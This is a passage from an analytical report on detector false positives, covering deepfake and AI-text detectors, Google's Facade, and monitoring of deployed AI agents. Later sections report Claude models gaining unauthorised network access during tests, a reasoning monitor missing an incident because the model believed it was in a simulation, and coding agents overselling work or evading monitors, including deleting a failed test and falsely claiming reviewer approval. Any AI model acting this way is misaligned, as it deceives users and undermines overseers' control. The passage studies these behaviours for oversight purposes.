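When generators change, developers may have to reset their detectors' thresholds, which can greatly increase false alarms. Von Stryk and Keuper ran UFD, the detector that flagged 99% of authentic images in Deepfake-Eval-2024, on 9,115 phone photographs from the web. It flagged 0.2% of them at one threshold and 39.1% at another.

Von Stryk and Keuper set both thresholds at the score where the false-positive rate equals the share of fakes missed. They set the first using real pictures and fakes from an older type of generator. UFD gives those fakes very high scores, so the threshold could be high too. They set the second using a 2026 competition set with modern fakes, whose scores overlap heavily with those of real pictures. Catching more of these fakes meant lowering the threshold into the range where many real pictures score.

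UFD's rate of 0.2% is therefore not reassuring, because at that threshold it detects almost none of the modern fakes. Four other detectors also looked usable at the first threshold, where they flagged 2% to 11% of the phone photographs, but they flagged 17% to 91% at the second. A few detectors flagged fewer photographs at the second threshold. AEROBLADE's rate fell from 95% to 52%, which is still far too high for use.

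Developers could instead set the threshold on authentic photographs, as in the quantile method, and accept the resulting recall. On the competition set, no detector caught more than 13.5% of the fakes at a false-positive rate of 5%, or more than 3.8% at a rate of 1%.

For ten of the twelve detectors, the false-positive rate varied by less than 8 percentage points between dark and bright scenes. The main exception, AIDE, flagged far more photographs taken in very low light. Von Stryk and Keuper inferred that the photographs were authentic from the camera details stored in each file. People can copy or forge these details, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct.

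### Real events and human writing labelled as AI

A false alarm on a news photograph can mislead the public about a real event. In October 2023, Israel released a photograph of a victim of the Hamas attack, and a free detector called AI or Not labelled it AI-generated. The news site 404 Media reported that Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, saw no sign that AI had produced the photograph. By then, people were citing the detector's result to dismiss it as a fake.

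People also make such accusations without a detector. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, runs a group of forensic experts who help journalists check suspected deepfakes. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak, describes a case in which a candidate for vice-president of Ghana said that a video of him giving a speech was a deepfake. The experts concluded that the video was authentic but had trouble demonstrating it, because showing that a recording is unaltered is harder than pointing to an alteration.

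In other cases, the experts could not reach a verdict. Detector results were inconclusive for a walkie-talkie recording from the war in Sudan, because radio speech has different frequencies from the speech in the detectors' training data. Some experts declined cases where the file's quality was too low. A detector that could likewise return no verdict would raise fewer false alarms on damaged or unfamiliar files, though a person would still have to deal with those files.

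Detectors of AI-written text have caused similar trouble for students. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven flagged the same 18. They wrongly flagged few essays by American schoolchildren.

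The likely cause was low perplexity. Many AI-text detectors flag text that is too predictable, unlike anomaly detectors, which flag text that is too surprising. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple phrases, which make their text more predictable. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false-positive rate fell to about 12%.

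Some newer detectors make far fewer mistakes. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on a large collection of human and AI text. The commercial detectors did better, and the best of them, Pangram, had false-positive and miss rates close to zero. The 2023 figures therefore don't apply to every current product. But a detector with a low overall error rate can still have a high one for a particular group of writers, so a school would need to know how it performs on writing like its own students'.

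### Anomaly detection on real networks

Computer security has the longest experience with anomaly detectors, and much of it has been disappointing. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators hardly used these detectors even though researchers had published so many.

Sommer and Paxson observed that machine learning is good at finding new items that resemble examples it already has, as a spam filter or a shop's recommendation system does. An anomaly detector has to recognise items that resemble none of its examples, and can treat those as suspicious only if the examples cover everything normal. They called this assumption a closed world. Real network traffic doesn't fit it well, because traffic varies enormously from hour to hour and new kinds of harmless activity keep appearing, though the assumption might hold for a machine that repeats a few operations.

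They also pointed out that mistakes have unusually serious consequences in this field. A poor recommendation does a shop little harm, while every false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Even when a detector correctly reports unusual traffic, the analyst still has to work out whether it is an attack, a fault or a new but permitted use of the network. Researchers also had few realistic public data sets for testing detectors, partly because real traffic contains private information.

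Sommer and Paxson advised researchers who apply machine learning to security to choose a narrow kind of threat, learn how the detector makes its decisions, and study its mistakes on real traffic. They did not conclude that machine learning was useless for security.

#### Google's Facade

Google's Facade follows much of that advice. It looks for employees, or intruders using an employee's account, who open documents, database tables or internal websites they have no reason to open. Google has used it since 2018, according to *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024).

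To score an employee's access to a document, Facade describes the document by the people who have opened it before, and the employee mainly by the colleagues they meet, review code with, or share a manager or budget with. Separate neural networks turn the two descriptions into lists of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the lists.

To train the networks without examples of attacks, Google takes real accesses and shuffles them, pairing one employee's access with another employee's description. The networks learn to give real pairs low scores and shuffled pairs high ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an ideal model trained this way would rank accesses by their lift:

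lift = P(access and employee together) / (P(access) × P(employee)).

An access is more suspicious when its lift is lower. Suppose that one in 1,000 accesses across the company is to a certain payroll table, but one in five accesses by payroll staff is. The lift for payroll staff is their rate divided by the company-wide rate, or 0.2 / 0.001 = 200. If the rate for chip designers is one in 100,000, their lift is 0.01, so an access to the table by a chip designer is far more suspicious than one by payroll staff.

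This avoids a common source of false alarms, because rarity alone does not make an access suspicious. If only three people ever open a document and all three work on the same project, the lift is high, so their accesses look normal. New employees also do not look anomalous just for being new, because Facade compares them with their colleagues rather than with their own past.

Facade removes other harmless oddities in two further steps. It discards events in which several people with similar colleagues open similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that they share a business reason. For requests to internal websites and services, this cut the false-positive rate needed to catch the highest-ranked attack events by a factor of more than 20, but made no noticeable difference for documents. Facade also groups each person's similar events and counts only the most suspicious one in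 each group, so a web page that triggers dozens of requests does not count dozens of times.

#### How Google tested it

To test the detector Facade, fifteen Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for an unreleased device. They chose their own methods, and investigators later matched about 1,000 log events to the employees' reports. Facade then had to find these events among all the company's ordinary activity.

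Kantchelian and colleagues measured the false-positive rate as the share of all events that analysts would have to audit, which is nearly the same when attacks are so rare. The highest-ranked attack event appeared within the top 0.0003% of events, and four appeared within the top 0.001%. Recall is low, but the designers accept this because one confirmed event would start an investigation that could uncover the rest.

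These rates are hundreds or thousands of times lower than most in the research on media detectors, but most audits would still be of innocent events. Google's simplified logs contain about 10 billion events a year, or 27 million a day. Auditing the top 0.001% of events over two weeks would mean about 3,800 audits to find four attack events. Kantchelian and colleagues consider it too expensive to rely only on audits of single events.

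Ranking people instead of events worked better. With ten audits a day, Facade would have found three or four of the 15 attackers over 14 days, so about 2% to 3% of the 140 audits would have been of an attacker. Real attackers are presumably rarer than 15 in a fortnight, which would lower that percentage. But ten audits a day is manageable for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and catching one real thief could easily justify the work.

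A Facade model trained on data that ended a year before the exercise performed about as well at the lowest false-positive rates as a fresh one, even though projects and teams had changed. Facade uses an up-to-date description of each employee and document, so the model only has to recognise a sensible match between the two. Facade could also still find attack events when Google contaminated its normal training data with up to four copies of them, although with 256 copies it did worse than chance.

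All of this is Google's account of its own system, and the test relied on the assumption that analysts would recognise every attack they audited. Kantchelian and colleagues also say that Facade uncovered several unsuspected malicious events within weeks of its introduction, but they give no numbers.

Facade works on one type of threat, in a company that keeps detailed records of who works with whom, and it needed a year of data and several custom filters. Its success therefore does not refute Sommer and Paxson. The method does not transfer directly to AI agents, which have no meetings, managers or colleagues to record. Kantchelian and colleagues leave open what could replace those records.

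### Harmless oddities as training data

The security company Sophos has tried using anomaly detectors to reduce another detector's false alarms. Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, describe a classifier of command lines, the typed instructions that administrators and attackers use to control computers. Developers usually train such classifiers on common, simple harmless commands because those are easiest to label, so the classifiers mistake rare, complicated harmless commands for attacks.

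Gelman and Bergeron ran three anomaly detectors for a month on Sophos's customer data, which contained about 50 million different commands a day. They removed near-duplicates from the results and used OpenAI's o3-mini to label each remaining command as harmless or malicious. They added the harmless ones to a classifier's training data.

The classifier's AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.89 on an expert-labelled test set drawn largely from real security incidents. A simpler classifier improved only from 0.71 to 0.77. The gains were smaller when the anomaly detectors used a sample of 4 million commands a day instead of all 50 million, and the simpler classifier hardly improved.

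The same classifiers had AUROCs of at least 0.997 on ordinary data from the three weeks after training, even without the extra examples. A developer who looked only at that test would have seen almost no room for improvement.

This account comes from a vendor, which reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no false-positive rate. The quality of the labels is also hard to judge. Analysts checked a week of results and found that almost 100% of the commands labelled harmless were harmless, but if 99.9% of unusual commands are harmless, labelling all of them harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. Any malicious command mislabelled as harmless would train the classifier to ignore similar ones.

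Still, Sophos's method could help with benign artifacts more generally, because it automatically finds unusual examples, including kinds that developers would not think to look for. Feng and colleagues reduced false alarms on Swahili by adding 20 harmless examples, but they chose those examples themselves.

### What happens to the items nobody flags

Field data can give a rough estimate of a detector's false-positive rate even if nobody checks the flags. When nearly all items are benign, the false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the share of all items flagged. Checking the flags gives precision. Recall cannot be calculated from either figure, because it depends on harmful items that the detector missed and nobody examined.

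A team could estimate recall by reading a random sample of unflagged items, but the sample has to be large. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor flagged 80 harmful sessions and left about 990,000 sessions unflagged. Suppose the team reads 3,000 of the unflagged sessions and finds nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions, or about 990, could be harmful, so recall could be as low as 7%. To be 95% confident that recall was at least 50%, the team would have to read about 37,000 unflagged sessions and find no harmful ones.

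Reading the unflagged sessions with the highest scores would probably find more missed cases for the same effort, but it would not give a reliable estimate of recall, because it would leave out harmful sessions with ordinary scores.

Planting known cases takes less work, but it measures recall only for cases like the planted ones. Google's volunteers were searching outside their normal work, which is what Facade looks for. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade cannot detect an employee who steals files from their own project, and adding more volunteers with the same instructions would not have shown how often that happens.

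## Monitors of deployed AI systems

AI companies now monitor their own models in real use, and some published figures from this monitoring during 2026. The figures cover far more activity than any laboratory test, but they don't all measure the same thing. A figure such as "2% of sessions" could be a false-positive rate, an estimate of how common misbehaviour is, or neither.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

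In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

Anthropic had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The search overlooked some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

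This larger search first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those transcripts and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage wasn't designed to detect misbehaviour, so the 1.9% is not a false-positive rate for it. If Claude had opened a software manual on a public website, escalating the transcript would have been correct, even though Claude had done nothing wrong. The four incidents involved seven test runs, so only about one in 1.3 million escalated transcripts recorded an incident. Such a low share is tolerable when a model reviews the transcripts, but people spending ten minutes on each would have needed about 1.5 million hours.

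The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. If the search had an independent chance r of finding each incident, it would find all four with probability r⁴, which is 5% when r is about 47%. The result therefore rules out only a recall below about 47%, with 95% confidence, and only for similar incidents. The same outside company had built all four tests, and Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it began the larger search. Misconduct that left no sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

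Claude's review could also have missed something. Anthropic separately tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they would have missed the incident that worried the company most. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, so the monitor treated the incident as causing no real harm.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic layers of monitoring inside the company: probes that read a model's activations, a reviewer model, an investigating agent, and a further automated investigation. People then respond to the findings.

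Layers like these can save a lot of money if each one passes on only a small share of what it receives. As an invented example, suppose that a probe costs almost nothing, a model's review costs 1 cent, an agent's investigation costs $1, and a person's review costs $20. Out of a million sessions, the probe flags 10,000, the model passes 500 of those to the agent, and the agent passes 50 to a person. The total cost is about $1,600. Having the model review every session would cost $10,000, and having people do it would cost $20 million.

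OpenAI's earlier system relied more on a single kind of check. In March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to review 99.9% of the coding work that AI agents did inside the company. People reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. The monitor had flagged everything that employees reported independently. This is encouraging but not a hard test, because employees can report only what they notice.

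OpenAI lists three kinds of evaluation for the newer system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the monitors. The audits are the most likely of the three to show how often the monitors flag harmless work.

False alarms also matter when a company uses monitoring to track whether its models are improving. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal use among the company's methods. Suppose 0.1% of sessions are harmful and a monitor catches 80% of them. If a new log format raises the monitor's false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the number of flags will rise by about 19%. Someone who looked only at the number of flags might conclude that the model was misbehaving more.

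### Random checks of unflagged activity

A random sample of unflagged sessions can show what a monitor misses, and a company with several layers of monitoring can send the sample to the next layer instead of having people read all of it. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor flags 10,079 and catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones. If the company also passes on a random 5% of the unflagged sessions, the next layer receives another 49,496, which will include, on average, one of the 20 harmful sessions the monitor missed. Each harmful session found in the sample represents 20 among all the unflagged sessions, so finding one would give the correct estimate of 20 missed sessions and 80% recall.

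More generally, let F be the number of flagged sessions and U the number of unflagged ones. Let p be the share of flagged sessions that turn out to be harmful, and q the share of sampled unflagged sessions that do. Then

recall ≈ pF / (pF + qU)

and

base rate ≈ (pF + qU) / (F + U).

The false-positive rate follows from the same four numbers, since (1 − p)F benign sessions were flagged and about (1 − q)U were not.

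One sample gives a rough estimate of recall. In the example, there is a 36% chance that the sample contains none of the missed sessions, which would put the estimate at 100%, and a 19% chance that it contains two, which would put it at 67%. If the company handled a million similar sessions every day, it would find about 30 missed sessions in a month, and its estimate would typically be within about three percentage points of the true recall.

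The sample makes the second layer's workload nearly six times as large. That may be acceptable if the second layer is a model, but the model's false alarms then become a problem. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign sessions in the sample, it will produce about 49 false alarms and one real case. Counting all 50 as real would give an estimate of 1,000 missed sessions and a recall of only 7%, so people have to check the flags before using them to estimate recall. The second layer can also miss harmful sessions in the sample, which makes the first layer's recall look too high.

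The company can also sample high-scoring sessions more often while still sampling the rest. Suppose it selects 25% of the unflagged sessions in the top tenth by score and about 2.8% of the others, which still comes to 5% overall. If 15 of the 20 missed sessions are in that top tenth, the sample will contain about four missed sessions on average instead of one. Because the two groups have different chances of selection, the company has to count each missed session it finds in the top tenth as 4 and each one it finds elsewhere as 36 to keep the estimate unbiased.

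### Misbehaviour in real coding sessions

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for two kinds of misbehaviour in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from coding agents used at Transluce, the AI research organisation that published the study.

One kind was overselling, in which an agent makes its work seem more complete or certain than it is. For example, an agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it failed to convert. The other was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens checks or reviews without the user's permission. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

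A language model judged each session using a written rubric. Claude Fable drafted the rubric from a plain description of the behaviour, annotated examples of it, and finished rubrics for unrelated behaviours. The researchers then reviewed the draft and rewrote parts by hand. The rubric included a definition, a decision procedure, and worked examples from sessions the researchers had spot-checked. Zhang particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among severe cases, and two later refinements to the rubric targeted them.

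The judge recorded whether the behaviour was present, whether the decision was a "tough call", and whether the case was severe. A case was severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as destruction that is hard to reverse.

Recording doubt separately from severity helps a team that reviews flags. Deleting a customer database is severe, even if it is unclear whether the user asked the agent to do it. Falsely claiming to have fixed a spelling mistake is clearly misbehaviour, but it is minor. If the judge gave only one score for suspicion, both cases might fall in the middle of the scale.

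| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The study's headline rate of around 2% for each behaviour therefore applies only to the public sessions, where it amounts to about 95 cases of monitor evasion and 86 of overselling.

These shares include any false alarms that remained among the judge's severe flags. The Transluce sessions allow a rough estimate of how many there might be. The judge flagged about 0.1% of those sessions for severe overselling, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher. If the rate were the same on SWE-chat, only about five of the 86 flags would be false.

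But the judge could easily make more mistakes on the public sessions. A team may let its agents add small changes to the main version without asking, and record this only in a document outside the transcript. The judge might then mistake permitted work for monitor evasion. If such permission is more common in the SWE-chat projects than at Transluce, some of the difference between the two rows comes from false alarms.

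#### Comparing two groups

For this reason, absolute rates from an AI judge are hard to trust. Anthropic also used language models to grade transcripts in its study of the four incidents, and could not check all of the models' decisions by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between experimental conditions than in the absolute rates.

The algebra supports this, provided that the judge makes mistakes equally often in both groups. If the groups have base rates b₁ and b₂, and the judge has a recall of r and a false-positive rate of f, the difference between the shares it flags is

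s₁ − s₂ = (r − f) × (b₁ − b₂).

Suppose r is 90%, f is 2%, and the base rates are 3% and 1%. The judge will flag about 4.6% of one group and 2.9% of the other. Both figures are too high, but the difference between them is about 1.8 percentage points, close to the true difference of 2 points.

If the false-positive rate differs between the groups, the comparison can be as misleading as the separate rates. Zhang warns against using the study to compare AI models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that mostly worked on unusual projects might look worse only because the judge made more mistakes on those projects.

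### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code originally asked users to approve most of an agent's commands, which amounts to raising an alarm each time. According to Anthropic, users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They were evidently willing to refuse some requests, although the high approval rate doesn't prove that the commands were safe. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans for individuals and teams. In this mode, a classifier decides whether to approve commands in place of the user.

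The classifier's published false-positive rate is 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, or about 40 wrongly blocked actions. This sample is large enough to estimate the rate for staff fairly well, but Anthropic doesn't state whether it includes actions the classifier didn't check. Claude Code allows many actions, such as reading files or editing them within the user's project, without consulting the classifier. If these made up half of the 10,000, the false-positive rate among the actions the classifier checked would be 0.8%.

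Some false alarms probably arise because the classifier lacks information. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. If an agent searches for a stalled job and cancels job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from the search or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this because text from tools may contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

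By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted, so it could flag a file sent to the company's own internal server as a leak. The company can fix this by adding the server to a list of trusted systems.

#### What a block rate shows

At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a blocked action. Anthropic calls this "evidence it's doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were correct. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and independent errors, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. If Gusto's sessions are typically that long, false alarms could explain all the blocks.

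The classifier has also changed since Anthropic measured the 0.4%. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks, Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment, and the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The extra information might also have reduced false alarms, but a classifier that blocks more attacks can block more legitimate work too. Anthropic's announcement in August gives no new false-positive rate.

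Another comparison in the announcement shows how false alarms can distort a measure of safety. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic presented this as evidence that auto mode is safer.

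Auto mode may be safer than manual mode, but the percentages of flagged sessions that were seriously harmful don't establish it. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flagged 63 seriously harmful sessions in each. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, because unattended work more often looks unusual, only 2.4% would be harmful. Auto mode would look safer only because it set off more false alarms. A fair comparison would divide the number of seriously harmful sessions in each mode by the number of all sessions in that mode, flagged or not.

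### When a false alarm stops work

A false alarm in a review queue takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't stop the agent. If the monitor also blocks the agent, the user loses time too, and how much depends on what happens after the block.

In Claude Code's auto mode, an agent that can't find another way to do its task may run into the same block repeatedly. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If each checked action had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur by chance only about once in 16 million attempts. But an agent that needs an untrusted internal server will probably be blocked every time it tries to connect, so one benign artifact could easily cause all three. A user at the keyboard can then approve the action, but when Claude Code runs without a user interface, the process ends. The same false alarm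 could therefore delay a supervised task by a few seconds or stop an unattended one for the whole night.

OpenAI's monitoring for outside developers can stop an entire conversation, and there is no general way to resume it. OpenAI's guide for those developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that the system can flag legitimate activity and that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. OpenAI tells developers not to retry the work automatically, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

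That check may take a while. The alert gives at most a general category of concern, and sometimes no reason, so the developer has to work out what happened from the company's own records. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action in advance. By the time it stops a conversation, the agent may already have deleted a file or sent data, and stopping the conversation does not undo that.

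These details affect how likely harm should be before a monitor intervenes. Suppose a harmful action would cost $10,000. If a false alarm costs 10 cents for a retry, the cost rule given earlier justifies blocking any action with at least a 0.001% chance of being harmful. If a false alarm costs $50 in lost work and checking, the chance must be at least 0.5%. If half of the harmful actions are already complete when the monitor intervenes, each correct intervention prevents only $5,000 of harm on average, and the required chance rises from 0.5% to about 1%.

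A company could use two thresholds, sending moderately suspicious sessions to a queue and stopping only the most suspicious ones. OpenAI already separates alerts from stops to some extent. For some types of request, its system can alert the developer but does not stop the conversation automatically. Whether it can stop the conversation depends on whether OpenAI can recognise the next request as part of it, not on how suspicious the agent's actions are.

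Too many interruptions can also lead users to avoid checks altogether. Anthropic reports that before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests turned off. A false-positive rate calculated from the remaining sessions would not reflect this loss of oversight.

### Comparing the published figures

The table sets out what each figure counts and what it reveals about the flags.

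| Figure | Items counted | Result | What is known about the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's transcript search | 481 million transcripts | 1.9% escalated by the first stage | They included the four known incidents and no others as severe |
| Claude Code, staff actions | 10,000 actions | 0.4% of benign actions blocked | All were false alarms by definition |
| Claude Code at Gusto | Number of sessions not given | About 10% of sessions had a block | The number of correct blocks is not given |
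| Claude Code, flagged sessions | Number of sessions not given | 2.4% in auto mode and 6.3% with manual approval had serious unrequested harm | The others may have contained milder or requested harm |
| Zhang, public sessions | 4,990 and 4,788 sessions | 1.9% and 1.8% judged severe | An AI judge applied a rubric that the researchers had refined |

The percentages of flagged Claude Code sessions come closest to showing how many flags are benign. But a flagged session without serious, unrequested harm isn't necessarily a false alarm, because it might contain a smaller mistake or something harmful that the user had asked for. Calculating precision from the 2.4% or 6.3% figure would require knowing what the safety systems were supposed to flag.

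The staff test gives a false-positive rate and a miss rate, but calculating precision, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, also requires the base rate of dangerous actions. If 1 in 1,000 checked actions were dangerous, the classifier's recall of 83% and false-positive rate of 0.4% would give a precision of about 17%. If only 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, precision would be about 2%.

The 83% recall may be an overestimate. Anthropic collected its 52 dangerous actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Like METR's collection of reward hacks, this set leaves out cases that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.
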